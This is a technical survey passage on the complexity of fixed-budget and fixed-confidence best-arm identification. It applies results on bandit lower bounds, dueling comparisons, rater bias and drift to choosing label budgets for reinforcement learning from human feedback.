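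Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, gives a simple example in which a learner must find out whether any of K components scores below a threshold. An oracle that knows which component is suspect spends the whole budget on it. A learner that doesn't know must check all K, and Degenne proves that its rate on some instance is as little as 1/K of the oracle's. In the worst case, no strategy for this problem does better than splitting the budget evenly.

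Finding the best arm is less extreme, but Degenne proves that it has no complexity even with two yes-or-no arms. The proof starts with two arms that almost never give a yes and have nearly equal means. In one alternative, the first arm's mean drops to about half the second's. In the other, the second arm gives a yes half the time. The learner can't divide its draws well for both alternatives, and on one of them it needs up to about 22 percent more draws than the oracle for the same error. The proof requires means of about one in a billion or less, although Degenne suspects that a sharper calculation would cover larger ones. With two arms, an even split never needs more than twice as many draws as the oracle, and it usually needs far fewer than that.

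For normal noise, Degenne proves that every algorithm does worse than the oracle by a factor of at least (3/80)·log K on some instance. This bound exceeds 1 only when there are more than about 380 billion arms. Carpentier and Locatelli's theorem covers any strategy, and their proof doesn't assume that the algorithm returns the arm with the highest average. Degenne, however, says the theorem applies only to algorithms that do, which would exclude Successive Rejects.

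A learner can estimate the means as it goes and move its shares towards the oracle's, as Track-and-Stop does, and in several algorithms the shares do converge to the right ones. But convergence describes typical runs, and the error probability depends on rare runs in which misleading early results also make the estimated shares wrong. These rare runs have little effect on the average number of draws, but they can change the rate at which a tiny error probability shrinks.

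### Three or more arms

Goldberger fills the gap between two arms and 380 billion. For K ≥ 3, every algorithm whose error goes to 0 on all instances has some instance on which its rate is at most

1 / (1 + log(K)/8)

of the static oracle's. The theorem covers yes-or-no rewards, normal noise with known variance and every other one-parameter exponential family, a class of distributions that also includes the Poisson. It answers Qin's question in the negative for any class of algorithms that includes all the fixed divisions.

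The case of three arms shows how the proof works. In the baseline, arm 1 is slightly ahead of arm 2, and arm 3 is far behind both. Goldberger considers two alternatives:

- Arm 2 has a clear lead over arm 1, and arm 3 stays far behind. The oracle spends nearly the whole budget on arms 1 and 2.
- Arm 3 is far ahead of the others. The oracle gives it 41 percent of the draws and the other two arms 29 percent each.

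In both alternatives, the learner can go wrong by getting data that look like the baseline, so its performance depends on how it divides its draws when it sees such data. To match the oracle, it must give 100 percent of those draws to arms 1 and 2 in the first alternative and 17 percent to arm 3 in the second. Together these require 117 percent of the draws, so in at least one alternative its rate can't exceed 1/1.17, or 85 percent, of the oracle's.

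Each additional arm j adds 1/(1 + √(j − 1))² to the total. The simple formula with log(K)/8 is a weaker version of this sum. The table gives both limits on the rate that an algorithm can guarantee on all instances, as a percentage of the oracle's rate.

| Arms | Total share needed | Limit from the sum | Limit from 1 + log(K)/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 117% | 85% | 88% |
| 10 | 180% | 55% | 78% |
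| 100 | 347% | 29% | 63% |

With 100 arms, every fixed-budget algorithm has some instance on which it needs nearly 3.5 times as many draws as the oracle to reach a very small error probability. Under normal noise, the oracle's rate matches the fixed-confidence benchmark, which Track-and-Stop reaches on every instance. In this sense, a fixed budget is harder than fixed confidence when there are at least three arms.

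The instances are artificial, though. Their gaps differ by ever larger factors, and for yes-or-no rewards Goldberger also sets all the means close to a single value. The resulting gaps are so small that a learner would need an enormous budget to detect them. The theorem doesn't predict how much a learner loses with a few hundred draws and ordinary gaps.

Since no algorithm can match the oracle everywhere, researchers need other goals. One is to achieve the best possible worst-case ratio to a chosen measure of hardness, but according to Goldberger, the known algorithms that do so take too much computation to use. Another is to find an algorithm that no other beats on every instance. An even split has this property with two yes-or-no arms. With three or more arms and normal noise of equal variance, Imbens and colleagues constructed an elimination algorithm in 2025 that beats the even split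 on every instance. For that case, their result answers another of Qin's questions, whether any other algorithm always does at least as well as an even split.

### Why FC2FB doesn't contradict these limits

In Balagopalan and colleagues' theorem for FC2FB, the exponent is smaller than the ideal N/A by a factor of about 4·log₂(N/Q), which is about 40 when Q = 100 and the budget is 100,000 draws. Goldberger's theorem requires a factor of at least 3.5 on some instance with 100 arms, so the two results are compatible. More generally, a learner needs at least K draws to try every arm, so a factor of order log N is large enough to include one of order log K.

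"No harder" also means different things in the two kinds of result. Balagopalan and colleagues ask how many draws are enough for a given error probability and accept a logarithmic factor. Qin asks about the limit of ln(1/P(error))/N, where even a factor of 1.01 matters. FC2FB's bound guarantees nothing in this limit, because log₂(N/Q) grows without bound and the guaranteed rate per draw goes to 0. An even split always keeps at least 1/K of the oracle's rate. But with 100 arms, N has to exceed about 3 billion before FC2FB's loss factor reaches 100, so the limit is a poor guide to which method to use.

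The reduction also works in only one direction, so it doesn't limit the cost of adding a certificate to a fixed-budget answer.

### Which results apply to comparisons

The lower bounds in this section are for draws from one arm at a time, so applying them to duels takes some care. FC2FB works with either kind of sample.

With only two options, each duel is a flip of the same coin, with unknown probability q. Kaufmann and colleagues' argument then gives κ_C = 1/d(q, 1/2) and κ_B = 1/d(1/2, q). If people prefer one answer 60 percent of the time, these are 49.7 and 49.0 comparisons. If they prefer it 90 percent of the time, they are 2.72 and 1.96. Fixed confidence again needs more comparisons, and the relative gap is larger on easy pairs. Unlike two yes-or-no arms, a single pair has a fixed-budget complexity, because the learner doesn't have to divide its draws between arms. Taking a simple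 majority attains the best rate whatever q is.

The theorems for many arms apply directly if the learner compares every option with the same reference answer. Each option is then an ordinary arm with yes-or-no rewards, and its mean reward is its win rate against the reference. Goldberger's limit holds here, where the best arm is the one that beats the reference most often.

If the options compete against one another, the proofs no longer work as they stand. Carpentier and Locatelli raise one arm's mean and leave the others unchanged, but the Borda scores of K options always add up to K/2, because every win for one option is a loss for another. Raising one score by 0.1 therefore lowers the others by 0.1 in total. The learner can also choose each option's opponent, which may give it more information than random opponents would.

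Degenne's general framework can still describe the search for a Borda winner if each pair of options counts as one arm. Eight options form 28 pairs, and Degenne's bound for even splits implies that spreading the comparisons evenly over them takes at most 28 times as many as the best fixed division, once the error probability is small. Finding how close an adaptive learner could come to the best division would require a separate calculation. Some loss seems likely, since misleading early comparisons can make a learner misdirect its remaining ones, just as misleading rewards can. The answer may be different for a Condorcet winner, because the number of comparisons also depends on how hard it is to find a strong opponent for each losing option.

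## What does each guarantee mean for learning from human feedback?

A language model can give an enormous number of answers to any prompt, so nobody can settle every choice with its own set of comparisons. Developers use comparisons to train a model instead. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

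1. Fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people.
2. Collect comparisons between pairs of answers and fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score.
3. Adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model of the first stage.

The second stage usually assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the difference between two scores determines the win probability:

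P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

An option that scores 0.85 higher than another then wins about 70 percent of their comparisons. The learner picks the scores that make the observed choices most likely. *Direct preference optimization* skips the reward model and adjusts the language model itself to make those choices likely.

Neither method includes a rule for when to stop collecting comparisons. According to Li and Yan, most implementations collect them once, from models that don't change during collection. A purchased batch of labels is therefore a fixed budget, and the developer can only decide how to allocate it. Fixed confidence is better suited to choosing between two finished models before release. The developer has a single question to answer, a wrong answer may be expensive, and collection can continue until the evidence is strong enough.

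### Label budgets in practice

Recent datasets vary greatly in size. HPDv3, which *PosterReward* (2026) describes, has 1.17 million annotated image comparisons. *RightDiff* (2026) pools about 109,000 pairs from four public sources. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses 9,846 pairs of answers with four labels each, and *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses 6,858 votes from people who tried out two generated websites. *PAWS* (2026) collected 500 comparisons for each of two robot tasks, 50 from each of ten people.

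These accounts give the number of comparisons and the rules for filtering them, but no target failure probability for the collection. *PAWS* tests afterwards whether the differences between methods are statistically significant, which is a way to assess what a fixed budget produced. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, chose their budgets to simulate expensive human feedback and to shorten training. With 1,400 comparisons, their best setting for choosing informative pairs gave a reward model with 59.7 percent accuracy, compared with 56.1 percent for ordinary RLHF. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5 and 54.9 percent, from a single run. Both tests used another model in place of human raters.

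All of these are research datasets, and they may not resemble what large developers collect.

Filtering the labels affects what can be learned from them. *ResponseRank* excludes ties, which make up 26 percent of its labels, from training and evaluation. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* also removes ties. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes a 2022 project that kept only comparisons where the rater expressed more than the weakest available preference. If 26 percent of judgments are ties and the rest split 70 to 30, only 52 percent of all judgments favour the better answer. A certificate based on the filtered data would describe the cases where people had a clear opinion.

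### Two thousand prompts

Suppose a developer has 2,000 prompts with two answers each, and on every prompt 70 percent of people prefer the better answer. A budget of 10,000 labels allows five per prompt. The majority of five is right with probability 0.84, so the developer can expect about 1,674 correct choices and 326 wrong ones, but won't know which ones are wrong.

Now suppose the developer wants to be 95 percent sure that all 2,000 choices are right. Dividing δ = 0.05 equally allows each prompt a failure probability of 0.000025. With a gap of 0.2, Hoeffding's bound then requires

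ln(40,000) / (2 · 0.2²) ≈ 133

labels per prompt, or 266,000 in all.

| Goal | Labels per prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right on 84 percent of prompts | 5 | 10,000 |
| Majority right on 95 percent of prompts | 15 | 30,000 |
| 95 percent confidence in all prompts, exact calculation | 95 | 190,000 |
| The same, by Hoeffding's bound | 133 | 266,000 |
| The same, with an unknown gap and a check after every label | 283 | 566,000 |

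Being 95 percent sure of being right on every prompt takes at least six times as many labels as being right on 95 percent of prompts.

*Minority Reports* (2025) analyses how quickly a majority vote improves. If each label is right with probability q, the error after n labels shrinks like (4q(1 − q))^(n/2), apart from a factor of order 1/√n. Halving the error takes about eight more labels at q = 0.7 and nearly 870 at q = 0.52. A single prompt on which people split 52 to 48 would need about 40,600 labels by itself, which could ruin the plan in the last row of the table.

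Few developers need a certificate for every prompt. If the labels are for training a reward model, an occasional wrong one matters less, and five labels on the same prompt may not be the best use of the money. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, with a large enough budget and under particular assumptions about the comparisons, labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones. *RightDiff* also focuses part of its data on hard cases. After training on 50,000 pairs, it selects 5,000 that the reward model judges correctly in only two to six of eight attempts for the next stage.

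### How a reward model shares labels

With a reward model, a label on one prompt also changes the predictions for others. Suppose the 2,000 prompts fall into ten kinds of 200, and within each kind the same property, such as brevity, makes an answer better. The learner then has to answer ten questions instead of 2,000. For 95 percent confidence in all ten answers, Hoeffding's bound requires 67 labels per kind, or 670 of the 10,000 available.

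The saving depends on one rule holding for every prompt of the same kind. If a tenth of the prompts are exceptions, 66 percent of the labels still agree with the rule, so the learner adopts it with high confidence and gets 200 prompts wrong. A separate vote on each prompt, with five labels per vote, would get about 326 wrong, so pooling still helps in this example as long as no more than about 16 percent of prompts are exceptions. With more labels, the separate votes would keep improving, but the learner would make the same 200 mistakes until it got a more flexible model.

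The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that each option has a single score and that these scores determine every preference rate. If A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, then A must beat C about 84 percent of the time. The learner can predict that rate without asking anyone to compare A and C. If people actually prefer A to C only 60 percent of the time, no set of scores fits all three rates, and collecting more data won't fix the mismatch.

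### Old comparisons and a fixed number of new ones

PSPL, the method of Agnihotri and colleagues described earlier, suits a developer who already owns some comparisons and can afford a fixed number of new ones. It has no stopping rule and issues no certificate. The full theorem multiplies the simple-regret bound given earlier by a factor for the old data:

√( 2·exp(−N(1 + p)²) + exp(−N(1 − p)³/4) ),

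where N is the number of old comparisons and p is a limit on the chance that the rater prefers the worse trajectory. At p = 0.2, 20 old comparisons multiply the bound by about 0.28, and 1,000 multiply it by about e⁻⁶⁴.

The second figure can't be right for every environment. The factor doesn't depend on how many states the old comparisons cover, yet 1,000 comparisons aren't enough to identify the best action in a million states. Agnihotri and colleagues say that poor coverage weakens the guarantee, so the printed factor is probably incomplete.

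Their model of the rater is more useful here. One parameter describes how consistently raters choose the trajectory they consider better, and another describes how close their idea of a good trajectory is to the true reward. Collecting more comparisons averages out the inconsistency, but if a rater's idea of a good trajectory is wrong, more comparisons from that rater repeat the same error.

In simulations, regret fell when the rater was better in either respect and with more old comparisons. To use PSPL, a developer would have to estimate both parameters. Agnihotri and colleagues also tested PSPL on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of over 500,000 human choices between generated images. PSPL's images ended with a higher estimated reward than those of DPS.

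### Randomized exploration and batches of questions

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, mix the two settings. The user supplies both a number of rounds T and a failure probability δ, and the accuracy follows from them. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. Draw a random reward function, with the most variation where the comparisons so far leave the most uncertainty.
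2. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy for that reward.
3. Run this policy and the previous one, and ask which trajectory is better.
4. Refit the reward model to all the answers.

After T comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is worse than the best policy by at most about √(κd³/T), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The reward depends on d features, and κ is larger when some comparisons are so one-sided that their results provide little information. If total rewards differ by at most 2, κ is about 9.5. With ten features, getting within 0.1 of the best policy then takes on the order of 950,000 comparisons. By the same formula, 10,000 comparisons give an accuracy of about 1, half the range of possible rewards. Unlike the bound for PEPS, which runs a dueling bandit in each state, this bound has no term for the number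 of states, but it assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The learner needs an answer before each new round, which is impractical if a person has to give it. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm that gathers unlabeled pairs of trajectories until labeling them would add enough information. It then selects the most informative pairs, and may select the same pair several times, until their labels would provide as much information as labeling every gathered pair once. It sends the selected pairs to the raters in one batch. With ten features and 10,000 rounds, one reasonable setting limits the algorithm to 89 batches.

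The PAC guarantee covers only the first algorithm. For the batched one, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a bound on cumulative regret, and they leave open whether a single algorithm could achieve both aims. Their experiments also test the low-regret versions. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, all of these did about as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward, and the batched algorithm with selected questions used far fewer comparisons than the others. The preferences came from the simulator's reward function, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with human feedback.

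### Choosing a model before release

A developer choosing between two finished models needs only one certificate. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a language model before and after training on 150 prompts, using three human raters who don't know which version wrote each answer. By the earlier Hoeffding count, 150 independent comparisons are enough to detect a gap of 0.1 but far too few for a gap of 0.02. A developer who sets δ in advance can keep collecting comparisons until a time-uniform confidence interval excludes one half.

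Three votes on each of 150 prompts give less information than 450 independent comparisons, because an unusual prompt affects all three votes. A similar problem arises when each rater judges many pairs. Suppose ten people make 50 comparisons each, as in *PAWS*, and two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.05. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the number of comparisons by 1 + 49 · 0.05, so the 500 comparisons are equivalent to about 145 independent ones. A δ calculated for 500 independent comparisons would be much too small.

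*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds this effect in tests on safety and toxicity ratings. A statistical model that tracks each rater across items needs a larger budget to reach a significant result than one that treats every rating as separate. The best way to use the budget also changes, and in one dataset the best number of raters per item rises from 40 to 100.

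A developer can also convert a precision target into a budget by running a pilot study, as *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) suggests. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of human labels. If 100 labels give an interval of ±0.10 around the win rate, an interval of ±0.02 takes about 2,500. This budget sets the width of the interval but doesn't guarantee a decision, because an interval of ±0.02 usually includes one half when the gap is 0.01.

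### When some models cost more to query

A large model can be far more expensive to run than a small one, so the cost of a comparison depends on which candidate models are compared. *Cost-Aware Best Arm Identification via Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) adapts Track-and-Stop to this case. The user gives δ and the cost of one answer from each model, and the learner looks for the Condorcet winner while trying to keep the total cost low.

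To rule out a model, the learner has to show that it loses to at least one other. Gharat and colleagues prove that the average total cost of any reliable learner is at least

ln(1/(4δ)) · Σ min (cₘ + cₙ)/d(pₘₙ, 1/2),

where the sum runs over the losing models m, and the minimum runs over the models n that beat m. The costs are cₘ and cₙ, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for m's probability pₘₙ of beating n. The best opponent is therefore the one that provides the most evidence per unit of cost.

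Suppose model A costs 10 per answer, and B and C cost 1 each. A beats B 60 percent of the time, and A and B each beat C 70 percent of the time. Ruling out B requires comparing it with A, which adds 546 to the sum. Ruling out C by comparing it with A would add 134, but comparing it with B adds only 24, so the total falls from 680 to 571. The saving is modest because comparing A with B accounts for most of the cost.

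Human labour can reduce it further. If a rater's time adds 20 to the cost of every comparison, comparing C with A costs 31 instead of 11, and comparing C with B costs 22 instead of 2. The user can account for this in the method by adding 10 to the cost of each model.

As δ goes to 0, the number of comparisons Track-and-Stop needs matches the lower bound. With ordinary values of δ, it may take a long time to benefit from the optimal allocation, because its forced draws here require every pair to have at least √t of the t comparisons so far. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so the learner rotates through the pairs for about 190², or 36,100, comparisons. Three models form only three pairs, so the rotation ends after about nine comparisons.

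Gharat and colleagues tested the method on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. The method had a lower cost than ordinary Track-and-Stop in all four categories tested, including text answers and image generation. The tests used δ = 10⁻¹⁰, where the lower bound is 13 times its value at δ = 0.05. A version with a simpler stopping rule based on confidence intervals had the lowest cost.

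The certificate assumes that a Condorcet winner exists, and Gharat and colleagues report checking this assumption on their datasets. If there is no Condorcet winner, the stopping test can still pass, as can Saad and colleagues' test on scores, and the learner may return a model that loses to another.

### When the raters are wrong

All of these guarantees concern what raters prefer. Suppose that on 100 of the 2,000 prompts, 70 percent of raters choose a confident but false answer over a correct one. With 133 labels per prompt, the learner can certify the raters' preference on every prompt and will pick the false answer on nearly all of those 100. With five labels per prompt, it would pick the correct answer on about 16 of them by luck. More labels therefore make the learner's choices less accurate on these prompts, even though the guarantee about raters' preferences still holds.

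Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, analyses this problem for a learner with a budget of n queries. A share α of the questions is hard in the sense that raters are systematically biased on them. There are two possible worlds with opposite correct answers to the hard questions. In one, raters favour the better answer with probability 1/2 + b, and in the other with probability 1/2 − b. If V is the value at stake on the hard questions, Gaikwad proves that in at least one of the worlds every learner loses on average at least

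(V/4) · exp(−nαk), with k = 4b · artanh(2b).

The printed bound is true but much too weak. For α = 0.1 and b = 0.1, it is almost zero after 1,000 queries, which suggests that a larger budget could solve the problem, but in Gaikwad's set-up no budget is large enough. Suppose the cautious answer is better in the first world and raters choose it 60 percent of the time. In the second world the bold answer is better, but raters choose it only 40 percent of the time, so they again choose the cautious answer 60 percent of the time. The labels look the same in both worlds, so the learner can't work out which world it is in, however many labels it collects.

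Gaikwad's remedy is a *calibration oracle*, which flags the hard questions so that the learner can concentrate on them and take a majority vote. In the example, the majority chooses the cautious answer in both worlds, so flagging alone doesn't help. It helps if the developer sends the flagged questions to better raters. If experts are right 60 percent of the time, about 150 of their labels are enough to tell which world is the real one with 95 percent confidence. If they are right 90 percent of the time, ten are enough. So few labels are enough only if one fact settles all the hard questions. If every hard question needs its own answer, the experts have to label each of them.

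Finding the hard questions is also difficult. Gaikwad suggests looking for questions on which two preference models disagree, but two models trained on equally biased labels may make the same mistake. Another suggestion is to compare the model's predictions with a separate audit set, which works if trustworthy judges have settled the audit questions.

The analysis is also limited because it treats labels on the remaining questions as coin tosses, keeps the bias constant, and describes simulations without reporting results. Better raters can still help, and spending part of the same budget on a few expert judgments of suspicious cases may achieve more.

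Disagreement among raters isn't always error, though. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* treats the distribution of human answers as the target, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains on the share of raters who prefer each answer. Estimating that share takes more labels than finding the majority. With five labels, the estimate can only be a multiple of 20 percent, and estimating a 70 percent share to within 5 points takes about 320 labels.

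### When raters or policies change

Raters get tired, receive new instructions or change their minds. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer answer A in the first 500 comparisons and 45 percent prefer it in the next 500. The overall rate is 57.5 percent. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require every comparison to have the same probability, so it still certifies an average above 53 percent. That is true of the whole period, even though most people now prefer B.

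Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, allow such changes as long as they are limited. In each of K episodes, M raters compare the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Each rater's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over all the episodes. Shi and colleagues prove that in the worst case every learner has a cumulative regret of at least the order of

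max(√(K/M), ω),

and their algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of this. With 10,000 episodes and an average deviation of 0.01, ω is 100. Going from one rater to 25 reduces the first term from 100 to 20, but the second stays at 100. Additional raters average out random noise but not a bias they share.

Pooling all labels as if they were unbiased can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that does this has a regret of order ω√K. In the example this is 10,000, so the learner may gain almost nothing from its data. Their algorithm gives less weight to the episodes it is least certain about. But no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss goes to zero if the average deviation doesn't shrink as the number of episodes grows.

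The policy also changes during training. A reward model learns from answers that an earlier version of the language model wrote. Training then produces different answers, and the reward model's scores may be less reliable on them. A certificate that one version beats another doesn't cover a version the developer trains later.

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes can help, but the choice of pairs matters. Li and Yan give an example with one good answer and two equally bad ones. An existing method, VPO, draws both answers in each comparison from its current policy. If it misses the good answer at the start, it can keep comparing the two bad ones and learn nothing about how either compares with the good one. Li and Yan prove that VPO has at least a 16 percent chance of remaining far from the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the penalty for moving away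 from the original model gets weaker. With a maximum reward of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, that number is about 11,000. Their own method compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They prove that its regret avoids this exponential growth, though only for a single prompt with a finite set of answers.
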